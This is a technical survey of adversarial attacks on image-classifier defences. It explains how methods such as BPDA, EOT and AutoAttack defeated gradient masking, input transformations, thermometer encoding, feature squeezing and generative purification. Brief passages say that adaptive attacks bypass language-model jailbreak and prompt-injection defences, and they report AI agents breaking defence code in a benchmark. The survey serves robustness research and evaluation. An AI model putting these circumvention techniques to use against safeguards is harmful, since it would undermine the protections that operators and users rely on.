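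| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The study scales its ℓ2 budgets to the size of the image, so they are not comparable with its ℓ∞ budgets. For the input transformations, it reports a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the table.

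Defense-GAN was the one defence that the study defeated only partly, leaving it with 55% accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) overlooks this result when it says that the study circumvented all seven defences.

Athalye and colleagues defeated Ma and co-workers' detector without using any of the three new tools. The detector estimates an image's local intrinsic dimensionality from the distances between the image and its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. Ma and co-workers had found higher values for adversarial images. Trying to lower the value by gradient descent is misleading because it moves the image towards its current neighbours, which change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and computed images that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of these as clean, compared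 with 98% of unaltered test images. High dimensionality therefore seems to be a side effect of certain attacks and not a general property of adversarial images.

Both forms of adversarial training roughly matched their original claims. Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking that the study recommends. The cascade version, which trains a second network partly on adversarial images computed for a first one, shows that usable gradients do not make a model robust. At half the usual budget, it retained about 15% accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training retained more than 70%.

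Adding a broken defence to adversarial training did not improve robustness in the study's tests. PixelDefend made no difference, and thermometer encoding lowered accuracy to 30% at a perturbation size of 0.031. The thermometer network was trained against a weaker attack designed for its encoding, so it did not learn to resist the stronger one.

Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training is difficult at ImageNet scale and that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives little protection against perturbations under other norms. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists poor scaling and poor transfer between threat models among the method's weaknesses.

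### Two randomised defences

Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and co-workers, randomly sets some of the units in each layer to zero every time the network classifies an image, and scales up the others to compensate. This resembles dropout, except that a unit's chance of being dropped depends on the absolute value of its output. Dhillon and co-workers found that dropping more units lowered accuracy on clean images and raised accuracy under attack.

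The original evaluation of the defence used a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. A one-step attack can be effective against an ordinary network, but this defence switches off a new random set of units on each pass, so the network that receives the perturbed image differs from the one that supplied the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues ran an iterative attack and summed the gradients from ten random draws at each step. They also had to fix a numerical fault in the defence, which made some gradients explode by dividing by numbers very close to zero. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The rate at which the defence dropped units made little difference to its robustness.

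These figures don't measure how reliably a perturbation works, since the network may classify the same image differently each time. Athalye and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement, counting an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. A perturbation that causes an error in 90% of runs would pass this test only about 35% of the time. Even so, accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10%.

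Xie and co-workers randomised the network's input and left the network itself unchanged. Their defence enlarges an ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 square. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and the defence picks a new one for each classification.

Xie and co-workers tried three attacks. One targeted the classifier without the random layer, another assumed a single fixed combination, and the strongest searched for a perturbation that worked on a small, fixed set of combinations. It still left 32.8% accuracy on the images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge.

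According to Athalye and colleagues, the strongest of these attacks overfitted to the combinations in its set, so its perturbations often failed on the others. EOT avoids this by drawing a new sample of the 12,528 combinations at every step, so the perturbation has to work on average across all of them. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the EOT attack reached its chosen target class on every image and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

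Both defences failed because one perturbation could fool nearly every version of the classifier that the random choices produced. Randomness would help more if the versions failed on different perturbations, but slightly resized copies of a photograph give the same network very similar inputs.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack has the same information and more chances to use it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
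2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. Adversarially trained thermometer networks had 80% accuracy against their designers' white-box attack, but only 67% against perturbations from another network.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. This attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class, so the success rate should be 100%. Ma and co-workers had attacked their own detector without a limit and never succeeded.
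4. Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss. Testing 100,000 random points within the budget is a very inefficient search, and an attack with useful gradients should do better.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, and many more. The ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues showed this sign when their measured robustness rose with the budget.

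Any of these signs means that the test needs a better attack. Their absence does not show that the defence is robust, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover every case of masking. Most of the signs come from comparing attacks. If a defence weakens every attack, the attacks can still rank in the expected order while all of them overstate robust accuracy. For example, a white-box attack that fools the model on 40% of images and a transfer attack that fools it on 30% would rank as expected, even if every image had an adversarial version within the budget.

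The sampling test is especially easy to pass. In the linear example for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the best perturbation shifts the score by 5.5. If an attacker moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the largest shift in 100,000 attempts would be about 0.4. Random sampling would therefore miss almost all adversarial images, whether or not the model masked its gradients.

A defender also has to show that no attack method works, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

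### Adaptive testing after 2018

Testing became more careful over the next two years. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the original claims, in most cases to that of a model without the defence.

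The researchers had chosen the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and they reported results for all of them rather than only those that failed. One, k-winners-take-all, is an activation function that masks gradients by design. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

None of the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues required a new technique, and their successful attacks were all simpler than those in the original papers. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary gradient descent on the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and adding complications only when that fails. Where gradients were unusable, they sometimes switched to attacks that need only the model's scores or labels.

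They also identified a problem separate from masking. Some evaluations used a loss that did not reliably indicate whether the attack had succeeded. An image could maximise the loss and still receive its correct label, in which case even a perfect search would have failed. They call a loss *consistent* if higher values always mean a stronger attack.

As with thermometer encoding, many of the combinations with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the underlying ideas may improve robustness, but object that the original tests could not show it.

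*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks similarly bypass language models' defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model processes).

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. This makes adaptive tests slow and their results hard to compare between papers. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack instead runs the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every model. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

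An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, a way of combining attacks that Athalye and colleagues had recommended. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, reporting either result alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, when the true figure is zero.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy found under any attack. Its maintainers value adaptive tests but consider them too time-consuming to standardise, so they restrict the models they accept. Entries must have generally nonzero input gradients, make no random choices, and contain no optimisation loop. These conditions correspond closely to the three types of obfuscated gradients. The maintainers say that defences outside these limits often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof of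 robustness.

At the start of April 2026, the leading network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Its robust accuracy was about 30 points higher than the 44.04% scored by the network of Mądry and colleagues. The leading network is much larger than theirs and was adversarially trained using 300 million synthetic images. All top ten entries build on networks trained with at least 20 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%.

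The leaderboard also includes several methods that smooth gradients. A network that Qin and colleagues trained with their linearity penalty retains 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one trained with the CURE curvature penalty retains 38.5%. A third method trains a network's input gradients to look like natural images, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.26%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later gained some robustness by matching gradients to edges.

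AutoAttack can itself overstate robustness. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, therefore invites adaptive tests, especially of models that AutoAttack flags as doubtful. The leaderboard shows each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest known robust accuracy, and the table lists four entries for which the two differ.

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best attack known | How the attack worked |
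|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | APGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus APGD transferred from the base network |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD, and Square Attack with 30 restarts |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that is already adversarially trained. Under AutoAttack, it appears to improve the leading network on each dataset by about two points. Under BPDA, both modified networks score slightly below the originals, so the apparent improvement came from gradient masking. The neural ODE adds a block designed to return perturbed inputs to a stable state. It shows the second warning sign, because perturbations computed on its base network fooled it on images where direct attacks had failed.

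### AI agents as attackers

Language models that can write and run code may be able to automate part of adaptive testing. To measure this, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave such agents a defence's description and code and asked them to produce adversarial images without further help. The score depends only on the defended model's accuracy on those images, so no human has to judge the result.

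To find defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 research papers. A simple text classifier and a language model narrowed these to 1,652 possible defences, from which they picked 211 distinct ones with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, often because it relied on outdated software. The remaining 46 papers supplied 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a Google self-study course that rewrites published defences in short, clear code.

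In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. By July, the best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the exercises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and 79% on its own. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Agents based on newer models would probably do better.

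The exercises are also versions of published defences, so the gap suggests that agents struggle more with untidy research code than with devising an attack. This weakens the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, at least for the kinds of defence that researchers have already broken. The models might have seen published breaks of some of the defences in training, but Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. Some defences may also fall to gradient-free attacks, which need little understanding of the defence. Carlini and colleagues caution that an agent's success does not prove that the original defence fails, because the benchmark may use a simplified version or poorly chosen settings.

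## Thermometer encoding, reduced bit depth and JPEG compression

Thermometer encoding and a set of image transformations, two of the defences that failed completely in the 2018 re-test, coarsen the input. They map many nearby images to one, so that a small change to the image does not change the classifier's input. PCA does this by discarding whole directions, whereas coarsening keeps every pixel but allows it fewer values, or replaces the image with a simpler one that resembles it.

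### What rounding erases and what it enlarges

Reducing bit depth is the simplest of the three methods. A digital image usually stores each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduce this to i bits by multiplying a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounding to the nearest whole number, and dividing by 2ⁱ − 1. With 3 bits, eight values remain, spaced 1/7 apart. People can recognise most images with far fewer colours than a computer stores, so Xu and colleagues expected the extra levels to help attackers more than classifiers.

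With 3 bits, pixels of 0.30 and 0.33 both become 0.286, so a change of 0.03 disappears. But a pixel of 0.35 becomes 0.286 and one of 0.36 becomes 0.429, so a change of 0.01 reaches the classifier as a change of 0.143.

For a linear score, these two effects cancel on average. Suppose the pixel values are evenly spread and the attacker moves each one by 8/255 (0.031) in the direction of its weight's sign. About 22% of the pixels cross a threshold and change by 0.143 each, so the average change is 0.031, the same as without rounding. An ℓ2 attacker can even benefit from rounding by concentrating the perturbation on pixels that lie just short of a threshold. With the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10 and equal weights, an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 shifts an unrounded score by 0.25 and a rounded one by about 1.1.

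MNIST is different because its pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1. With 1 bit, the only threshold is at 0.5, and Xu and colleagues note that a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel across it if the pixel starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. This robustness to ℓ∞ attacks is real, but it depends on the dataset, as Tramèr and colleagues warned. The filter also doesn't stop an attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount. The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the number of changed pixels reduced accuracy to 0% with or without the 1-bit filter.

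He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured how much an attacker who knows about the rounding must change an image to fool the classifier. Since rounding gives zero gradients, they ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on the network without it. After each step of the attack, they rounded the image and checked whether the real classifier mislabelled it. They repeated this from random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

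On MNIST, rounding to 1 bit raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.38 to 3.86, but the attack still succeeded on every image. The distance was only 1.69 at 2 bits and 1.43 at 3 bits, so even slightly finer rounding removed most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits raised the distance from 0.214 to 0.945, and the attack again succeeded every time.

The CIFAR-10 figure exaggerates the benefit, because the search didn't use the rounding thresholds and crossed them only by chance. When He and colleagues attacked a detector that included the same 3-bit classifier, they found adversarial images at an average distance of only 0.601, and even closer ones may exist. An image evades that detector only if the predictions with and without rounding are similar, so these images generally fooled the rounded classifier too.

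### Thermometer encoding

After ordinary rounding, the network still receives one number for each pixel. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces that number with a list of zeros and ones. With l levels, entry k is 1 if the pixel's value is greater than k/l, and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. A brighter pixel has more ones, and the codes of two pixels three levels apart differ in three entries.

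Thermometer encoding was meant to break the local linearity that Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had earlier blamed for adversarial examples. In an ordinary first layer, a pixel x with weight w contributes wx, so raising the pixel by ε always adds wε. After the encoding, each level has its own weight, and the pixel contributes the sum of the weights for all the levels it has passed. If some of these weights are positive and others negative, the contribution can rise and fall several times as the pixel gets brighter, so the same small change can have different effects at different brightnesses.

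The encoding increases the number of inputs tenfold but reduces the possible values of each pixel from 256 to ten. Like ordinary rounding, it is weak near the thresholds. A pixel of 0.66 keeps its code under any change of up to 8/255, but a pixel of 0.69 can rise to 0.72 and gain a seventh 1, which adds that entry's full weight in the first layer.

Between thresholds the code is constant, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack that searches over the encoded inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). On CIFAR-10, a network with the encoding and ordinary training kept 50% accuracy under this attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. When they also used LS-PGA for adversarial training, accuracy reached 79.16%, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier defence under the strongest white-box attack then known. On MNIST, accuracy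 was 94.30%, compared with 93.20% for the best earlier defence.

The re-test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked the encoding with BPDA, using a ramp in place of each jump on the backward pass. For entry k, the ramp is

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding the ramp up recovers the code. (The paper rounds it down, which would turn every entry into 0.) The ramp's slope is 1 for levels that the pixel has passed and 0 for the others, so for a pixel of 0.66, the attack adds up the loss's derivatives with respect to the first six entries and moves the pixel accordingly. This gradient is only approximate, because the real effect of a small increase depends only on the seventh entry, but it was accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

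Without adversarial training, the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy fell to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy under the LS-PGA attack, but their own attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%.

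Buckman and colleagues' own tests had already revealed the problem, because a transfer attack did better than LS-PGA. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, so LS-PGA had failed to find adversarial images within the budget for at least 13% of the test set. The re-test lowered accuracy by another 37 points, to 30%.

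### Transforming the image before classification

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, placed five transformations in front of ImageNet classifiers:

- **Cropping and rescaling** takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges them, and averages the predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each pixel value to 3 bits.
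- **JPEG compression** describes small blocks of the image as sums of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, generally more heavily for the fine ones. Guo and colleagues set the quality to 75 out of 100.
- **Total-variation minimisation** discards about half of the pixel values at random. It then reconstructs an image that roughly matches the remaining values and has as little variation between neighbouring pixels as possible.
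- **Image quilting** rebuilds the image from patches of 5 × 5 pixels, taken from a database of one million patches of clean photographs. For each position, it finds the closest patches in the database and, in the randomised version, picks one of the ten closest.

Earlier results for JPEG were modest. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and co-workers in which compression at a quality setting of just 10 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM perturbations of 16/255.

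Guo and colleagues wanted a transformation that was hard to differentiate and made random choices, so that attackers would struggle even if they knew how it worked. They rejected median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They also saw differentiability as a weakness of adversarially trained networks. By this standard, a defence could succeed even if adversarial images remained just as close to the originals.

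In their main tests, the attacker did not know about the transformation. They first attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, then gave the perturbed images to networks trained on transformed images. Quilting resisted 80% to 90% of these attacks. In a harder test, the attacker had the weights of the network trained on transformed images but still ignored the transformation. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak even against this attacker. The table compares the accuracy of the other three with that of the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues. The ℓ2 length of the perturbations averaged 6% of the image's. The DeepFool attack repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary.

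| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacks on ensemble adversarial training used the complete defended model, while those on the transformations left out the defence.

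Athalye and colleagues attacked the complete models, using EOT against cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both against total-variation minimisation and quilting. With perturbations limited to 1% of the image's L2 norm, the smallest budget in the original paper, the strongest defence had kept more than 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 0% and made the model predict the attacker's target class every time.

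An attacker can influence a quilted image without contributing any of its pixels, because the perturbation can change which clean patches are selected. Guo and colleagues reasoned that the perturbation cannot survive quilting, since the quilted image contains only clean pixels. However, if two clean patches are almost equally close to part of the input, a tiny change can switch one for the other and alter all 25 pixels at once, just as a tiny change near a quantisation threshold can move a pixel by a whole step.

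The designers told Athalye and colleagues that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process. The defence would then depend on secrecy, and the attack shows that it offers little protection once the attacker knows the process.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues recognised that rounding alone was unsafe. If an image consists of pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, it looks uniformly grey to a person, but a 1-bit filter can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. They therefore proposed *feature squeezing* as a way to detect attacks:

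1. Run the classifier on the original image and record its probabilities for all classes.
2. Run the same classifier on one or more squeezed versions of the image, produced by reducing the bit depth or smoothing.
3. For each squeezed version, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones. The sum lies between 0 and 2.
4. Reject the image as adversarial if the largest sum exceeds a threshold.

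Rounding and smoothing are meant to cover different attacks. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while a median filter removes isolated pixels with extreme values. The defender needs only clean images to set the detection threshold, and Xu and colleagues chose thresholds that would wrongly reject no more than about 5% of them. Against eleven attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, the best combinations of rounding and smoothing caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

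On CIFAR-10, the detector was much weaker against some attacks than its average suggests. It caught nearly all images from the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest possible perturbation, but only 21% of successful FGSM images, although their ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.016 was half the usual budget. It caught 55% of those from an iterative version of FGSM at 0.008. Most of the eleven attacks searched for small perturbations, which raised the average. Rounding and smoothing can easily undo a perturbation that is only just large enough to change the classification, so the results already suggested that an attacker could evade the detector with a slightly larger one.

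Xu and colleagues also combined a 1-bit filter with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. At a budget of 0.4, larger than the 0.3 used in training, accuracy under PGD was 14.84% for the adversarially trained network alone, 87.60% for an ordinary network with the filter, and 94.21% for the combination. The attacker did not know about the filter. Still, some of this improvement is probably real, because most MNIST pixels are too far from the filter's threshold of 0.5 for a change of 0.4 to move them across it.

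He and colleagues replied with adaptive attacks on the individual squeezers and an early version of the detector. Median filtering gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to an adversarial image was 0.205 with a 2 × 2 filter and 0.214 without one. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 filter reduced the distance from 1.38 to 0.61, perhaps because a filter that large also removes parts of the digit.

The detector they attacked compared predictions for the original image, a version with reduced bit depth and a smoothed version. They followed the gradients for the original and smoothed versions together, leaving out the reduced-depth version because it has no useful gradient. They then kept only images that all three versions of the classifier treated alike. The attack succeeded on every image from both datasets. On MNIST, the average distance was 4.76, 23% more than for the 1-bit filter alone. On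 CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average detection score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for unaltered images, and a lower score means an image is less likely to be flagged.

The MNIST result does not apply directly to the final version of feature squeezing. He and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3076 from an early version, and their images had an average score of 0.209. The final detector's MNIST threshold was 0.0029, which would reject images with scores near 0.209. Its CIFAR-10 threshold was far more lenient, at 1.14, but this version also used a different set of squeezers.

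In a second reply, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) bypassed the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by using existing attacks at stronger settings, and reported that the images showed minimal visual distortion. The low detection rates for FGSM had already pointed to this weakness. Xu and colleagues had argued that larger perturbations might make images unrecognisable, but these attacks succeeded without perturbations that large.

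### Networks that round their own weights and activations

Quantised networks apply rounding inside the model, usually to save memory and computation on phones and other small devices. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, describe the operation as

q = clip(⌊X/S⌋ + Z, q_min, q_max)

Here X is a weight or an activation (the output of a unit), S is the size of a rounding step and Z is an offset. The brackets mean rounding down, and clipping keeps q within the available integers (16 in a 4-bit network). With S = 0.4, activations of 1.19 and 1.21 become 0.8 and 1.2 after conversion back to the original scale, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.4.

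Rounding a network's activations masks its gradients from an attacker, but rounding only its weights does not. Rounded activations change only in jumps, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere. Rounded weights are still a fixed set of weights, and the output varies with the image as it does in any network. Huang and colleagues do not make this distinction when they discuss gradient masking in heavily quantised networks.

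Huang and colleagues, who write mainly about language models, call the resulting resistance to gradient attacks a false sense of security. An attacker can compute a perturbation on a full-precision copy of the network and transfer it to the quantised one. According to Huang and colleagues, such attacks often have a higher success rate against quantised networks than against unquantised ones. They also suggest EOT, but EOT averages over random choices, and ordinary rounding makes none. BPDA is more direct, as it replaces each rounding step with the identity function when computing gradients. Designers commonly use the same approximation to train quantised networks, so the attacker often already has a suitable gradient.

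They also argue that quantisation actually makes networks less robust, because rounding turns smooth class boundaries into staircases, and the rounding errors in each layer combine with the perturbation and grow as they pass through the network. They cite earlier studies in support, but rounding an activation can erase a small change as well as enlarge it, and in the linear case above the two effects balanced on average. An attacker who searches on the quantised network itself can look for perturbations that cross many thresholds, which matters more when the steps are large. Rounding should therefore change robustness little at 8 bits, where a step is 1/255 of the range, but could have a larger effect at 4 bits, where a step is 1/15.

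## Projecting inputs with learned generative models

Natural images make up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and random pixel values almost always look like static. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, natural images lie near a manifold, a smooth and usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Several defences also assume that adversarial images lie off this surface. If so, moving an image to the nearest point on the surface should remove the perturbation and keep the content. PCA does this with a flat surface, while a generative model, which learns to produce images like those in its training data, can follow a curved one.

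### Autoencoders

An autoencoder with a narrow middle layer is the closest nonlinear analogue of PCA. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, tested two autoencoders on MNIST. One compressed the 784 pixels to k numbers, which the classifier received instead of the image. The other was a denoising autoencoder trained to recover clean digits from digits perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.25.

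Average accuracy over FGSM budgets from 0 to 0.5 was 13.76% with no defence, 51.09% with compression to 40 numbers, and 95.55% with denoising. Denoising followed by compression to 80 numbers gave 96.27%.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the autoencoders. Sahay and colleagues left out white-box attacks because they thought an attacker was highly unlikely to have so much information. With full knowledge and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do much better than guessing. Four years earlier, Gu and Rigazio had found that an autoencoder and classifier together were easier to fool than the classifier alone.

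The black-box results suggest that the denoiser had learned to undo one type of perturbation. It was trained on perturbations from a network with the same architecture as the classifier. Perturbations from a larger network reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy less, to 18.54%, but reduced the defended classifier's accuracy more, to 78.37%. A denoiser that moved images to the nearest natural digit should have handled both types of perturbation about equally well.

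Autoencoders can also damage clean images. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, placed one in front of a breast cancer classifier without retraining the classifier, and accuracy fell from 85.1% to 70.0%. When they placed an autoencoder after the convolutional layers instead, accuracy fell only to 82.4%.

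### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, by Song and co-workers, uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Multiplying these predictions together gives a probability for the whole image. Song and co-workers argued that adversarial images mostly have low probability, and designed PixelDefend to replace each input with a more probable image nearby:

1. At the first pixel, compute the PixelCNN's probability for each of the 256 possible values.
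2. Choose the most probable value within a fixed distance of the pixel's current value.
3. Move to the next pixel and repeat, using the values already chosen as context.
4. Classify the finished image.

Choosing one pixel at a time only approximates the most probable image within the allowed distance.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and co-workers, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image, so all the images it can produce lie on a surface with at most as many dimensions as z has entries. The defence has two steps:

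1. Use gradient descent to search for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input x.
2. Discard x and classify G(z).

Song and co-workers reported 46% accuracy for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They dismissed attacks on the complete system because differentiating through the purification would take a lot of computation and the gradients would vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* avoided this calculation with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. BPDA's identity approximation suits PixelDefend because PixelDefend can change each pixel's value only slightly. On MNIST, a BPDA attack on Defense-GAN succeeded 45% of the time.

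PixelDefend's 46% depended on gradients that were hard to compute, which is a form of masking. Defense-GAN's generator can also produce images that the classifier mislabels, a problem that would remain even if the defence's gradients were easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's outputs and found such images close to a test digit. A perfect projection would leave these *on-manifold adversarial examples* unchanged, because they already lie on the generator's surface.

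Athalye and colleagues therefore report 0% accuracy for the principle behind Defense-GAN. The implemented defence kept 55% accuracy because its search for z is imprecise, so this figure is not evidence that projection works.

The manifold hypothesis may still be true of natural images, but a classifier can make errors on the manifold as well as away from it. Projection removes the errors away from the manifold but does not change where the class boundaries cross it. As with PCA, the defence helps only if an attacker has to move further within the manifold to reach a boundary.

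### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by reversing a process that gradually turns them into noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one in a defence called DiffPure, which classifies an image x as follows:

1. Add random noise n to the image: x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x + √(1 − α(t\*)) · n. The time t\* sets the noise level, and α falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1.
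2. Run the reverse process from t\* back to 0. At each of many small steps, the diffusion model removes some of the noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier trains on adversarial images, so the defence can protect an existing classifier and does not depend on a particular attack. If t\* is too small, the perturbation survives, and if it is too large, the noise destroys the image's content. Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

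They proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as noise is added, and took this to mean that noise washes the perturbation out. But the theorem does not establish how close the two distributions are at t\*. With the usual noise schedule and pixels scaled to between −1 and 1, the noise at t\* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.32 per pixel, five times the attacker's limit of 8/255 (about 0.063 on this scale). However, a perturbation that uses the full limit on all 3,072 inputs has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, and the noise typically moves the image only about a tenth as far in that direction. The noise therefore hides the perturbation in each pixel but not in the image as a whole, and the reverse process has to remove most of it.

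A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original. The bound is lowest at t\* = 0, when there is no purification and the distance is the length of the perturbation. At t\* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the bound is more than 30, while the perturbation's length is 3.5. The theorem is a reason to keep t\* small, but it does not show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

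### How testers computed DiffPure's gradients

An ordinary gradient calculation stores the intermediate results of every reverse step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the *adjoint method*, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation along the path and needs a fixed amount of memory. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in solving that equation are small.

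Using these gradients in AutoAttack, with 20 random draws per step, they measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison had 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 40.93% robust accuracy, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

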